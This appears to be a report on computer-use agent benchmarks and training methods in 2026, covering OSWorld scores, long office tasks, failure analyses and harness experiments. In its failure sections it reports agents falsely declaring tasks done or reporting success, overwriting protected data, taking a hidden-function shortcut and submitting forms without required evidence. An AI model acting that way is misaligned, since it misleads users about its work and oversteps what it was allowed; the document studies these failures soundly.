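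Even the number of tasks varies, because developers may leave out eight Google Drive tasks that network problems can stop from starting properly. An agent that completes 289 of the remaining 361 tasks scores 80.1%. If it attempts all 369 and fails those eight, it scores 78.3%.

### Scores from autumn 2026 and what people can download

Most of the newest open-weight scores come from developers' own reports, often with few details about the test.

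| Model | OSWorld-Verified | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Hosted service; the related open weights can't process images |
| Kimi K3 | 84.8% | Open weights, custom licence |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.3% | Open weights |
| Nex-N2.5-Pro | 82.2% | Weights announced as "coming soon" |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 82.0% | Open weights, MIT licence |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 80.8% | Open weights, MIT licence |

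The 86.1% in the top row isn't a score for an open-weight model. Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised its weights for the following week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a news report, accordingly ranks it among open models. But the weights released on 12 August are for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which Qwen describes as text-only. Only the hosted version accepts images, so the downloadable model can't process screenshots.

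Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B don't have this problem. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the open-weight model as having native vision, and Qwen3.8-27B also processes images. Qwen's result is more striking because its model comes within half a point of Kimi K3, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. Qwen's previous model of the same size scored 63.9%. The two MiMo models, which Xiaomi released in September, have the most permissive licence in the table.

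Not every recent open model scores this well. Meta's Muse Glimmer scored 65.9%, averaged over four attempts at each task, even with 200 steps.

Qwen's model card gives settings for several other tests but none for OSWorld-Verified. Steel.dev finds no step budget, number of runs or harness settings for the MiMo scores. Self-reported figures aren't necessarily inflated. Anthropic's own average for Claude Fable 5 was 85.0%, below the official 86.0%. But the results for StateAct and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that an undisclosed change of harness could raise a score by anywhere from a few points to more than ten.

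On OSWorld-Verified, Qwen3.8-27B scores 1.7 points below Claude Fable 5, a gap of about six tasks out of 361. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the tasks have serious errors, so this gap is too small to show which model is better. The benchmark now has little room left to separate the strongest models. Kimi K3 leads MiniMax M3 by less than ten points on OSWorld-Verified, but it scores 58.3% to MiniMax M3's 22.3% on the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

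## Computer workflows that take people hours

Tasks in the original OSWorld took college students a median of two minutes. In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a successor, *OSWORLD 2.0*, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Open-weight models that come close to the best closed models on the short tasks finish far fewer of the long ones.

### What the tasks contain

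Some tasks require the agent to use email, a bank account and a spreadsheet. Others use only one program, such as FreeCAD, where the agent has to rebuild a machine part from an engineering drawing. Tasks involve an average of 2.44 applications or services, compared with 1.35 in the original OSWorld. Because changes to live websites can break a task, the XLANG team built 31 of its own, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and Booking.com. The team can reset these sites before each run, and the checker can read their records afterwards.

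In ten tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. In six, the agent should notice that evidence is missing or contradictory and ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts prepared for that task.

The checker inspects the final state of the computer, using about 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent passes, while binary completion requires passing all of them. Ordinary code does most of the checking. For judgments such as whether an email suits its recipient, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers yes-or-no questions, which account for 11.5% of the total score. Its answers matched human ones 98.5% of the time in a validation test, so it probably matters little that the same model is also tested on the benchmark.

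About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and drew on online discussions and their own work. Two annotators timed each task but gave ranges such as two to five hours, so the 1.6 hours is a rough estimate. A specialist who uses the software every day might be faster.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, a researcher has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs reimbursed. The user tells the agent to look for receipts in the inbox, check them against a bank account, and take personal details from an earlier expense report. One run went as follows:

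1. The agent read the reimbursement policy, which lists an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It needed these codes about 280 steps later.
2. It searched the inbox for flight and accommodation receipts. One Airbnb receipt listed $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and $247.38 in tax, and the agent had to pick out the total, $2,353.99.
3. At step 139, it opened the earlier report to find the employee number and cost centre, which appeared nowhere else.
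4. At step 249, it filtered the bank transactions by travel and matched two flights and two stays to the receipts.
5. It wrote a short Python program that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
6. It filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

The task also includes an email that can arrive midway and change the claim, and an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

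The submitted claim had an error in the location for the daily allowance, and its attachments were missing some images. It earned a partial score of 0.76 but counted as a failure under binary scoring. Both scores are informative, because a finance office might well send such a claim back, but an employee who only had to fix those errors would have saved much of the work.

### Results at launch

The XLANG team gave each model up to 500 steps. The models marked "batched" could make several tool calls in one step.

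| Model | Weights | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | Closed | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | Closed | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | Closed | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
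| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Closed | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, only about eight points more than MiniMax M3 and ten more than Kimi K2.6. Each open model completes roughly nine of these short tasks for every ten that Opus completes, but fewer than one of the long tasks for every four. Batching accounts for little of the gap on the long tasks, since Opus still completed 18.5% of them without batching.

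The open models also made less progress on the tasks they failed. MiniMax M3 passed no checkpoints in 45% of its runs, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5. More steps might help it somewhat. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows MiniMax M3's partial score rising from 8.2% with 150 steps to 16.6% with 300 and 22.3% with 500, while GPT-5.5 gained nothing beyond 300.

Dividing cost per task by the completion rate changes the ranking. MiniMax M3 then costs about $52 per completed task, GPT-5.5 about $196 and Claude Opus 4.8 about $351. But a MiniMax user would have to find the one successful run in about 22 and clean up after the others. The few tasks it completes are probably among the easiest.

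### How the runs failed

To study the failures, the XLANG team had GPT-5.5 label reports of four models' runs, and people verified the labels. A run could have several labels, and each figure below is the share of runs with a given label.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped with work or checks outstanding | 83.3% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
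| Drifted from the request or lost its constraints | 48.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% | 81.5% |
| Misread or misused the screen | 20.4% | 46.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Ran short of steps or time | 0.9% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 31.5% |

All four models usually stopped too early, often declaring a task finished without checking the result properly. MiniMax M3 lost track of the request more often than the closed models did, and this was its largest difference from them. That may help explain why it does so much better on OSWorld-Verified, where a six-action task gives it little to keep track of. The labels also include a possible scoring or environment problem for 31% to 43% of runs, so some failures may not have been the agents' fault.

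In a purchase-order task, several agents missed updates. An accountant asks the agent to fill in a form according to rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent works, the manager makes an exception for a camera, raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to keep reading the chat and correct lines it has already filled in. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed a late approval. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, changed the protected row and wrote rejected purchases into the form.

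Other agents guessed when they should have asked. In a visa task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped before submitting the form and asked for a new certificate. In weaker runs, the agent submitted the application without the required financial evidence.

The XLANG team concludes that agents are weakest when they have to recover unstated information, track many items, resolve conflicts or keep up with changes. The scores support this only weakly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both had partial scores of about 49% overall, and they scored between 45% and 53% on these four groups of tasks. Each also completed three of the ten tasks with mid-task messages, which is higher than its overall completion rate. The better evidence comes from the team's checks of individual runs to see whether an agent had reached a particular difficulty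 and failed because of it.

Every model analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Spending more would help only if the agent noticed the right mistakes. MiniMax M3 spent the largest share but had one of the lowest scores.

Agents also fail when the screen changes before they can act. In one travel-booking task, the user wants a Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice in Paris, but a pop-up offering $88 off keeps moving around the page. By the time the agent has taken a screenshot, located the Close button and clicked, the pop-up has moved. Claude Opus 4.7 still got past the pop-up, and GPT-5.5 completed the task by calling hidden functions of the website, a shortcut that raises safety concerns. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with constantly changing screens. The XLANG team therefore overstates the problem when it calls it a structural limitation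 that no amount of extra reasoning can overcome.

### Length is only part of the difficulty

The next table groups the tasks by how long the annotators expected a person to take, and gives each model's binary completion.

| Expected time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
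| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Completion rates fall sharply only for tasks longer than about two and a quarter hours. For shorter tasks, they fall more slowly than they would if the risk of failure were the same every minute. With a constant risk, doubling a task's length would cut GPT-5.5's completion rate from 24% to about 6%, but it completed 19% of the tasks in the next group. The groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, even the strongest models failed at least three quarters of the shortest tasks, which suggests that much of the difficulty has little to do with length.

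Tasks that people find easy are often hard for agents. The XLANG team called a task easy for people if people finished it in less than 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models had an average partial score above 70%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11% were also easy for agents, while 44% were hard for them, with an average score below 30%. The percentages imply that only nine tasks were easy for people, of which one was easy for agents and four were hard. The average includes MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which did poorly throughout.

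The explanation is still plausible. A person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, or watch an edited video and see what is wrong with it. In one task, a user who is afraid of spiders wants them blacked out in a 19-second game clip. The agent chose a suitable tool and kept the video at the right length, but at one point it covered the right side of the picture when the spider was on the left, a mistake anyone watching the result would have noticed.

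Agents also have difficulty switching between programs. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 181 tasks in 17 Windows programs, and most tasks involved at least two programs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 50.3% of the intermediate checks but completed only 20.4% of the tasks. The gap between partial progress and completion therefore appears on much shorter tasks too, since an expert needs only about 28 actions per task even in the hardest group.

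Li and colleagues also compared tasks of similar length. The completion rate was 46.2% for single-program tasks that needed an average of 10.9 actions and 14.3% for multi-program tasks that needed 11.3. These figures come from few tasks (46.2% is either 6 of 13 or 12 of 26), but the difference is large. Failures also tended to begin early. When Gemini 3 Flash worked from screenshots alone, it made its first error at one of the first three checkpoints in 71% of the feasible multi-program tasks, which is too early for gradual forgetting over hundreds of steps to be the cause.

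### Repeating the same job

Much office work takes a long time because it is repetitive. For *OS-Marathon*, Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026) built 100 such tasks, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report or marking a class's exam papers. Each task takes a person roughly 50 to 200 steps. GPT-5.4, using its built-in computer controls, handled 51.4% of the individual items correctly but completed only 11.5% of whole tasks. It completed 16.2% of the tasks that take people up to 100 steps and 6.8% of the longer ones.

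People completed 82.6% of whole tasks and got 80.5% of individual items right. The first figure could not be higher than the second if both were simple averages over tasks, so the human rate is best treated as approximate.

GPT-5.4 often stopped before going through every item. In an insurance claim with five supporting files, it entered two of them and moved on to the covering email. It then typed the subject into the address field, left out the attachments and never sent the message.

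The two open-weight models, OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed no tasks. Both are small, older models, so this result doesn't indicate how a model such as Kimi K3 would do.

Results got worse when Wu and colleagues gave each receipt or exam paper to a separate agent. For Agent S2.5 with GPT-5, the share of items handled correctly fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one run, the fifth agent deleted the receipts that earlier agents had uploaded, failed to find them again and gave up. The sixth saw a form with its number fields already filled in, uploaded one receipt and reported success. Unlike HiMAP-Travel's planners, these agents had no shared ledger to reject conflicting choices.

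Showing the agent how to do the job helped more. Wu and colleagues recorded one person handling a few items and gave the agent the relevant part of the recording at each step. This raised the share of correct items from 25.3% to 41.2%.

### Scores since June

By July 2026, scores above 60% on OSWorld 2.0 were being reported for newer models. The ones that leaderboards list are partial scores, so the comparable figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is its partial score of 54.8%. Comparing them with its binary score of 20.6% would wrongly suggest a threefold improvement. Steel.dev's page *OSWORLD 2.0* describes GPT-5.6 Sol's 62.6% as OpenAI's own partial score and notes that its binary score is unpublished. Yutori lists partial scores of 62.7% for the same model and 70.6% for Claude Opus 5. Neither page lists the Sai agent, so they don't show whether a figure quoted for it is a partial or binary score.

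The results are also confusing because sites feature different scores. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks models by partial score because partial scores separate the models better.

A partial score can't be converted into a completion rate. GPT-5.5 and the batched Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score at launch, but Opus completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its maximum reasoning setting instead of the medium one, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%.

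By 3 September, the highest partial score on Yutori's list was 77.9%, from Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K3 had reached 58.3%, well above the 22% of the best open-weight models in June and slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's score at that time. At least by this measure, open-weight models have made rapid progress on long tasks. The newer results come from Yutori's list rather than the official leaderboard, which had not changed since 25 June, and Yutori sells an agent that appears on its own list. Yutori lists no OSWorld 2.0 result for Qwen3.8-Max, although Alibaba published one for a rival, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when it released Qwen3.8.

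*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, does include Qwen3.8-Max and counts only complete successes. It tested models in November on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, including 12 that combine a desktop computer with a phone. The overall column averages seven scores, one for each platform and one for the combined tasks.

| | Linux | Windows | macOS | Overall |
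|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 68.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 30.4% |
| GLM-5.3-753B | 68.8% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 20.8% | 4.2% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.3% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |

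Kimi K3 also trails the best closed models by a wide margin on OS-Omni, but task length can't be the main reason. OS-Omni's tasks take people an average of 68 steps and only about 200 seconds, so they are far closer in length to the original OSWorld's than to OSWorld 2.0's. The operating system seems to matter more, since Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 all did much better on Linux than on Windows or macOS. Open models nearly match closed ones on OSWorld-Verified, but that benchmark runs entirely on Linux, so the result may not carry over to the computers most people use.

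The Qwen results are harder to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B's developer reports a score of 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified, but the model completed none of OS-Omni's 48 Linux tasks. Harder tasks alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop. OS-Omni requires all models to use the same response format and shows them only the current screen and their last three steps, and much of the drop could be because Qwen3.8-27B works poorly under those conditions. Qwen3.8-Max's 13.1% may be low for the same reason. That score is also for the hosted model, not the open weights, which are text-only.

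The errors Shen and colleagues describe resemble those in OSWorld 2.0. Agents forget copied information, leave files unsaved and stop at a screen where the task only appears finished. In a banking app, one agent sent the same transfer twice. In a travel app, another made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a booking the user needed was missing.

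## Experiments on building open computer-use agents

As with trip planning, controlled experiments show more clearly than rankings what improved computer-use agents. Some developers trained the same base model on different data or added training stages one at a time. Others kept the model fixed and changed only the harness.

### Recording people at work

XLANG Lab built OpenCUA from recordings of people using their own computers. Its recording tool runs in the background and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees. The dataset, AgentNet, contains about 22,500 tasks in more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Just over half were recorded on Windows, and the rest on macOS and Ubuntu. In one task, a person opens Spotify, searches for the singer Cui Jian and plays one of his songs.

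A recording shows where the person clicked but not why. XLANG Lab first splits each recording into pairs of a screen and the action the person took next. One model then writes reasoning that could connect the two, and another checks it. For the Spotify task, the reasoning might be that the search box is open and the next step is to type the singer's name. Fine-tuning then trains a new model to produce both the reasoning and the action from the screen.

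ByteDance also tried adding reasoning after the fact, but gave up because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the company's annotators instead said their thoughts aloud while they worked, and software transcribed the speech and matched it to their clicks. The annotators included both experts and novices, and the novices' recordings show how people explore unfamiliar software and recover from dead ends.

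A model can evidently learn even when the reasoning it trains on is reconstructed. OpenCUA-32B completed 34.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model it started from, completed 3.9%. The skills also carried over between operating systems. In a separate experiment, training only on Ubuntu recordings, or only on Windows and macOS recordings, improved results on tests for all three systems.

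OpenCUA-32B's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B looks much smaller when measured one step at a time. *OpenCUA* (2025) introduces AgentNetBench, a quick test that compares a model's next action with several acceptable ones at each step of recorded tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 67.0% on these steps but finished only 5.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, while OpenCUA-32B averaged 79.1% and finished 34.8%. Errors compound over a task, which probably explains much of the larger gap in completed tasks, though the two tests also use different tasks.

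Human recordings may help newer base models less. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, trained three base models on different kinds of data and tested them on OSWorld tasks held out from data generation. Their own method for generating data starts with a verified successful run and picks three to five points where the screen offers new options. From each point, a model proposes a different task and an agent attempts it. For example, after a run has opened a folder and selected a report, a new task could be to rename the report or attach it to an email.

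| Base model | No added training | Human data | Tasks invented by a model | Branching from verified runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V-9B | 0.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.9% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.8% | 16.4% | 17.8% | 20.6% |

Human data helped the two weaker models but not Qwen3-VL-8B, perhaps because its developer had already trained it on similar material. Branching helped all three, though Qwen3-VL-8B's gain amounts to only eight more tasks if the test had 214, as the percentages imply. The generated data also contains errors. An automatic verifier selected which runs to keep, and its judgments matched people's on 87 of 100 runs.

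Broader training data doesn't guarantee a better agent. *ScaleCUA* (2026) covers six operating systems with data from automated agents and human experts. It reports that its agent hit 60.6% of the targets in OSWorld-G, about the same as OpenCUA-32B's 59.6%. But ScaleCUA-32B finished only 17.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks within 50 steps, about half as many as OpenCUA-32B.

### Practice on virtual machines

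When a model is trained only to imitate people, its training data doesn't include the results of its own mistakes. ByteDance partly addressed this by having annotators supervise UI-TARS-2 as it worked on a virtual machine. At each step, the annotator could accept the model's proposed action or replace it with a better one. The training data therefore included situations created by the model's own actions.

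Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, automated most of the process. Their training cycle at the food-delivery company Meituan works as follows:

1. Generate a task. A model receives a role, a skill and some files, such as those of a teacher preparing lecture slides. It writes a request together with the code that will check the result. The system runs this code on a virtual machine and returns any errors until the code works.
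2. Filter the task. A reference agent attempts it, and people inspect some of the cases in which the checker and a separate reward model disagree. The researchers also remove tasks that closely match benchmark tasks in their wording, set-up or checking code.
3. Attempt it. The model in training makes several attempts, with more effort going to tasks that it solves only sometimes.
4. Check it. The code inspects the final state of the machine and returns a pass or a fail.
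5. Learn from successes. A judge model removes unnecessary steps from successful runs, and the model in training learns to imitate the remaining steps.
6. Learn from failures. The system compares a failed run with a successful one and finds the first step at which the agent went wrong. It trains the model to prefer the better action at that step. It also trains the model to stop and plan a repair on the next screen instead of carrying on.
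7. Repeat the cycle with the improved model.

Models often invent plausible requests that nobody could carry out, and writing the checker together with the task guards against this. The repair training is meant to correct agents' tendency to overlook their own errors.

Step 6 uses direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

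loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(better)/*p*₀(better)) − log(*p*(worse)/*p*₀(worse))])

Here *p* is the current model's probability of giving a response, *p*₀ is the probability before this stage, β sets how strongly the change from *p*₀ to *p* affects the loss, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 1 the loss falls to about 0.22.

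Xue and colleagues added the components one at a time to two base models. The table shows the gain in percentage points from each.

| Added component | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller set of mouse and keyboard operations | 4.84 | Already present |
| Imitating a small set of example runs | 2.62 | 2.14 |
| Imitating its own successful runs | 3.13 | 3.69 |
| Learning from failures | 3.21 | 3.02 |
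| Another round of learning from successes and failures | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Total | 15.70 | 10.67 |

In the first column, the OSWorld-Verified score rises from 41.0% for the Qwen model to 56.7% for EvoCUA-32B. Learning from its own attempts accounts for 8.24 points in total, just over half of the gain. The largest single improvement came from a simpler change, a better list of possible actions. An agent that can't triple-click or hold down Shift while clicking will struggle with some spreadsheet tasks, however much it practises. The split isn't accurate to two decimal places, because delays and small changes on the screen can alter a score even when the model's settings stay the same.

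Adding more training data brought diminishing returns. In a separate experiment, training an early version of OpenCUA-72B to imitate successful runs raised its score by 2.61 points with 20,000 samples, 6.79 with 226,000 and 8.12 with a million. The whole project used more than a million hours of AI chip time.

Training for computer use also made EvoCUA-32B worse at some other things. Its score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. The share of targets it hit on ScreenSpot-Pro also fell, from 57.1% to 49.8%, even though it finished more tasks. Xue and colleagues attribute the declines to the general training data they mixed in, which lacked the written reasoning that the Qwen model had been trained on. This is plausible, since OpenCUA-72B showed no such decline after the same kind of training.

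The comparison of EvoCUA-8B with Step-GUI-8B is less convincing. Both started from the same Qwen model, and EvoCUA-8B scored 46.1% while Step-GUI-8B scored 40.2%. Xue and colleagues say that this strictly isolates the value of their method, but the two teams used different training data and procedures, either of which could explain the difference.

UI-TARS-2 provides a cleaner test of reinforcement learning, because ByteDance compared the model before and after this training, which was mainly on web tasks. Its score on Online-Mind2Web, a test on real websites, rose from 83.7% to 88.2%. It also improved on OSWorld, from 43.0% to 47.5%, and on AndroidWorld, from 64.6% to 73.3%, so some of what it learned on websites carried over to desktops and phones. The OSWorld gain is 4.5 percentage points, which the report gives as nearly 10.5% because it measures the gain relative to the starting score.

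Many of UI-TARS-2's practice tasks had no code that could check the result, so the model itself judged whether an attempt had succeeded. On 300 runs labelled by people, its judgments had an F1 score of 83.8, a measure that reflects both missed successes and failures counted as successes. It accepted a relatively large number of failed runs. ByteDance suggests that training still worked because a failed run often contains many correct steps, which are worth reinforcing.

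GUI-Owl is another family of models for operating interfaces. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter GUI-Owl model that predates GUI-Owl-1.5 finished 34.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks within 15 steps. OpenCUA-32B finished 29.7% with the same step limit, so a small specialised model can beat a much larger one.

The projects also differ in what other researchers can reuse. OpenCUA's training data, weights and code are all public. Xue and colleagues link only to EvoCUA's weights and code, so others can run and modify the model but can't repeat its training exactly. Xue and colleagues list UI-TARS-2 as a closed-weight model, although ByteDance has described the model's training in detail.

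### Choosing among several attempts

Changing the harness requires no training. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent S3, an improved version of Simular's Agent S2. With GPT-5, Agent S2 completed 48.8% of OSWorld tasks. Removing its separate high-level planner raised this to 57.9%, and adding a coding agent raised it to 62.6%. The average time per task fell from 39 minutes to 15. The planner had probably become a hindrance because its plans could go out of date and GPT-5 could keep track of a short plan without it.

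Agent S3 can also attempt a task ten times and submit one of the attempts. A model compares the screenshots from before and after each action and describes what changed. For a click, it also receives a marker showing the exact spot and an enlarged view of the result, which help it detect, for example, that a Save button didn't respond. Another model then compares all ten descriptions together and picks the best attempt.

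Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' figures help explain why ten attempts raised GPT-5's score only from 62.6% to 69.9%. In 159 of the 361 tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and the judge chose a successful one in 78.4% of those tasks. These numbers imply that all ten attempts failed in about 21% of tasks, so even a perfect judge would have reached only about 79%. People who checked the judge's apparent mistakes found that in many cases it had chosen a valid solution that OSWorld's checker had rejected.

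Comparing the attempts directly worked better than scoring each one separately. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, a single attempt averaged 49.8%. Scoring ten attempts separately and picking the highest-scoring one gave 50.4%, while comparing their written accounts gave 60.2%. A judge that saw only screenshots reached 56.0%.

A mix of attempts by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.6%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues say this surpasses human performance, but it beats the students' 72.36% by less than one task.

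Ten attempts are expensive, since one GPT-5 attempt cost an average of $0.72, or about $7.20 for ten, before judging. Separate virtual machines don't always isolate the attempts, because several could send the same email or change the same online shopping basket.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a different harness, in which a small model such as EvoCUA-8B acts by default and a stronger model is used only when needed. One monitor checks for repeated actions and lack of progress, and calls in the stronger model when the agent seems stuck. Another identifies milestones at which the stronger model should check the work. The researchers report similar success to using the strong model throughout, at up to 74.6% lower cost. The approach works because many steps are routine and signs of trouble are often visible. For example,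 EvoCUA-8B's failed runs were on average 2.8 times as long as its successful ones.

### Mixing code with clicks

Many computer tasks are easier with a script than with a mouse. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three agents. An orchestrator splits the task into parts and gives each one to a programmer, which writes and runs scripts, or to an operator, which uses the mouse and keyboard. For example, to resize every picture in a set of nested folders, the programmer can write one script, while the operator would have to open and save each picture.

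The researchers tested the programmer and the operator separately and together on OSWorld.

| Available actions | All tasks | Office | Browser, email and video | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 35.7% | 40.9% | 16.2% | 62.5% |
| Clicks only | 50.7% | 43.5% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Both | 60.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 75.0% |

The combination helped most with office software, where it scored more than 21 points higher than clicks alone. Office tasks often mix work that suits a script, like changing hundreds of cells, with work that requires looking at the result. The small drop on operating-system tasks amounts to one task out of 24.

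The gain depends on choosing well between code and clicks. When Song and colleagues replaced OpenAI's o3 with the smaller o4-mini as orchestrator, the combined system's score fell to 43.4%, below the score for clicks alone. All three agents ran on closed OpenAI models. Song and colleagues released the code and suggest OpenCUA or UI-TARS as an open replacement for the operator, but they didn't have the computing resources to test one.

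### Writing one program per step

CoAct-1 gives each subtask to either the programmer or the operator. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, instead lets one model combine code and clicks in a short Python program at each step. The program can contain loops and conditions, so a result can determine the next action without another call to the model. In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to send an email, and its program copied the draft from the screen and compared it with a saved version. It clicked Send only if the two matched, whereas a fixed list of clicks would have sent the email whatever the draft said.

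The full version of the harness also lets the model decide when it needs a new screenshot and keep a list of unfinished work. Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that don't require the internet. The mean partial score was 64.9% with the full harness, compared with 45.3% with a harness that allowed only mouse and keyboard actions, several at a time. The models also needed about half as many steps with the full harness. The average of the published results for individual models shows that the share of tasks fully completed rose from about 20% to 31%.

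All eight models improved, but the weaker ones gained the most. GPT-6 Astra's partial score rose from 67.1% to 75.7%, while GLM-5.3-Flash's score more than doubled. The partial score of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, rose from 40.7% to 59.2%, and its completion rate rose from 15.9% to 22.0%.

Writing programs explains only part of this improvement. For three of the models, Zhou and colleagues added the main changes separately:

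| Model | Mouse and keyboard | Shell commands added | One program per step | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9% | 57.2% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0% | 50.9% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| Average | 34.8% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 62.2% |

Most of the gain came from letting the models use shell commands, which added almost 20 points on average, compared with about 6 for combining actions in one program and less than 2 for the remaining features. The smaller differences may be partly due to chance, because there were only 82 tasks and Zhou and colleagues describe the figures as coming from "selected runs".

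OpenGCUA's first release includes the harness, prompts and records of all eight models' runs, but no trained model. It also includes an early version for real Macs, which the researchers tried on four tasks. In the runs they selected, GPT-6 Astra completed all four tasks and Qwen3.8-Max completed three. Qwen used 19.4 times as many reasoning tokens, but it cost an estimated $1.49 per task, compared with $18.29 for GPT-6 Astra.

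Four tasks are too few to compare the models' success rates, but one run shows a difficulty that may not appear on a prepared test machine. Qwen3.8-Max tried to inspect an Amazon page in the background, but its screenshot captured the shopping site Taobao, which was in front.

### Is editing a file by code a GUI skill?

An agent asked to change the background of two slides can open the presentation, find the right menu and change each slide, or it can edit the file with a script without opening the program. A checker that inspects only the finished file will pass both methods. Researchers disagree about whether the second method shows any ability to use a GUI.

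Those who would count it point out that the user asked for new backgrounds and didn't ask the system to make them by clicking. Zhou and colleagues argue that what matters now is how well a system completes work on a real computer, whatever method it uses. They note that OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 Astra recommends writing short programs over relying mainly on separate mouse and keyboard actions. Other developers are moving in the same direction. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), for example, cites Microsoft's Mage-VL-Cowork, which learns to combine the two approaches.

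Agents that can write code still need visual skill. CoAct-1's programmer finished only 16.2% of the browser, email and video tasks by itself, while the combined system finished 66.5%, so the system must have depended heavily on using the screen. The two skills may even support each other. ByteDance trained one version of UI-TARS-2 partly with access to a terminal and other tools and partly with the GUI alone, and another version only with the GUI. The first version did better on tasks that allowed only the GUI.

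The opposing view is that a benchmark of GUI use should test whether an agent can find and operate the controls. An agent that completes a task with a script hasn't shown that it can do this, and some software can be operated only through its GUI. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had to turn off Agent S3's coding agent for AndroidWorld because the phone emulator didn't allow it. Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified results accordingly lists models tested without coding actions in a separate table.

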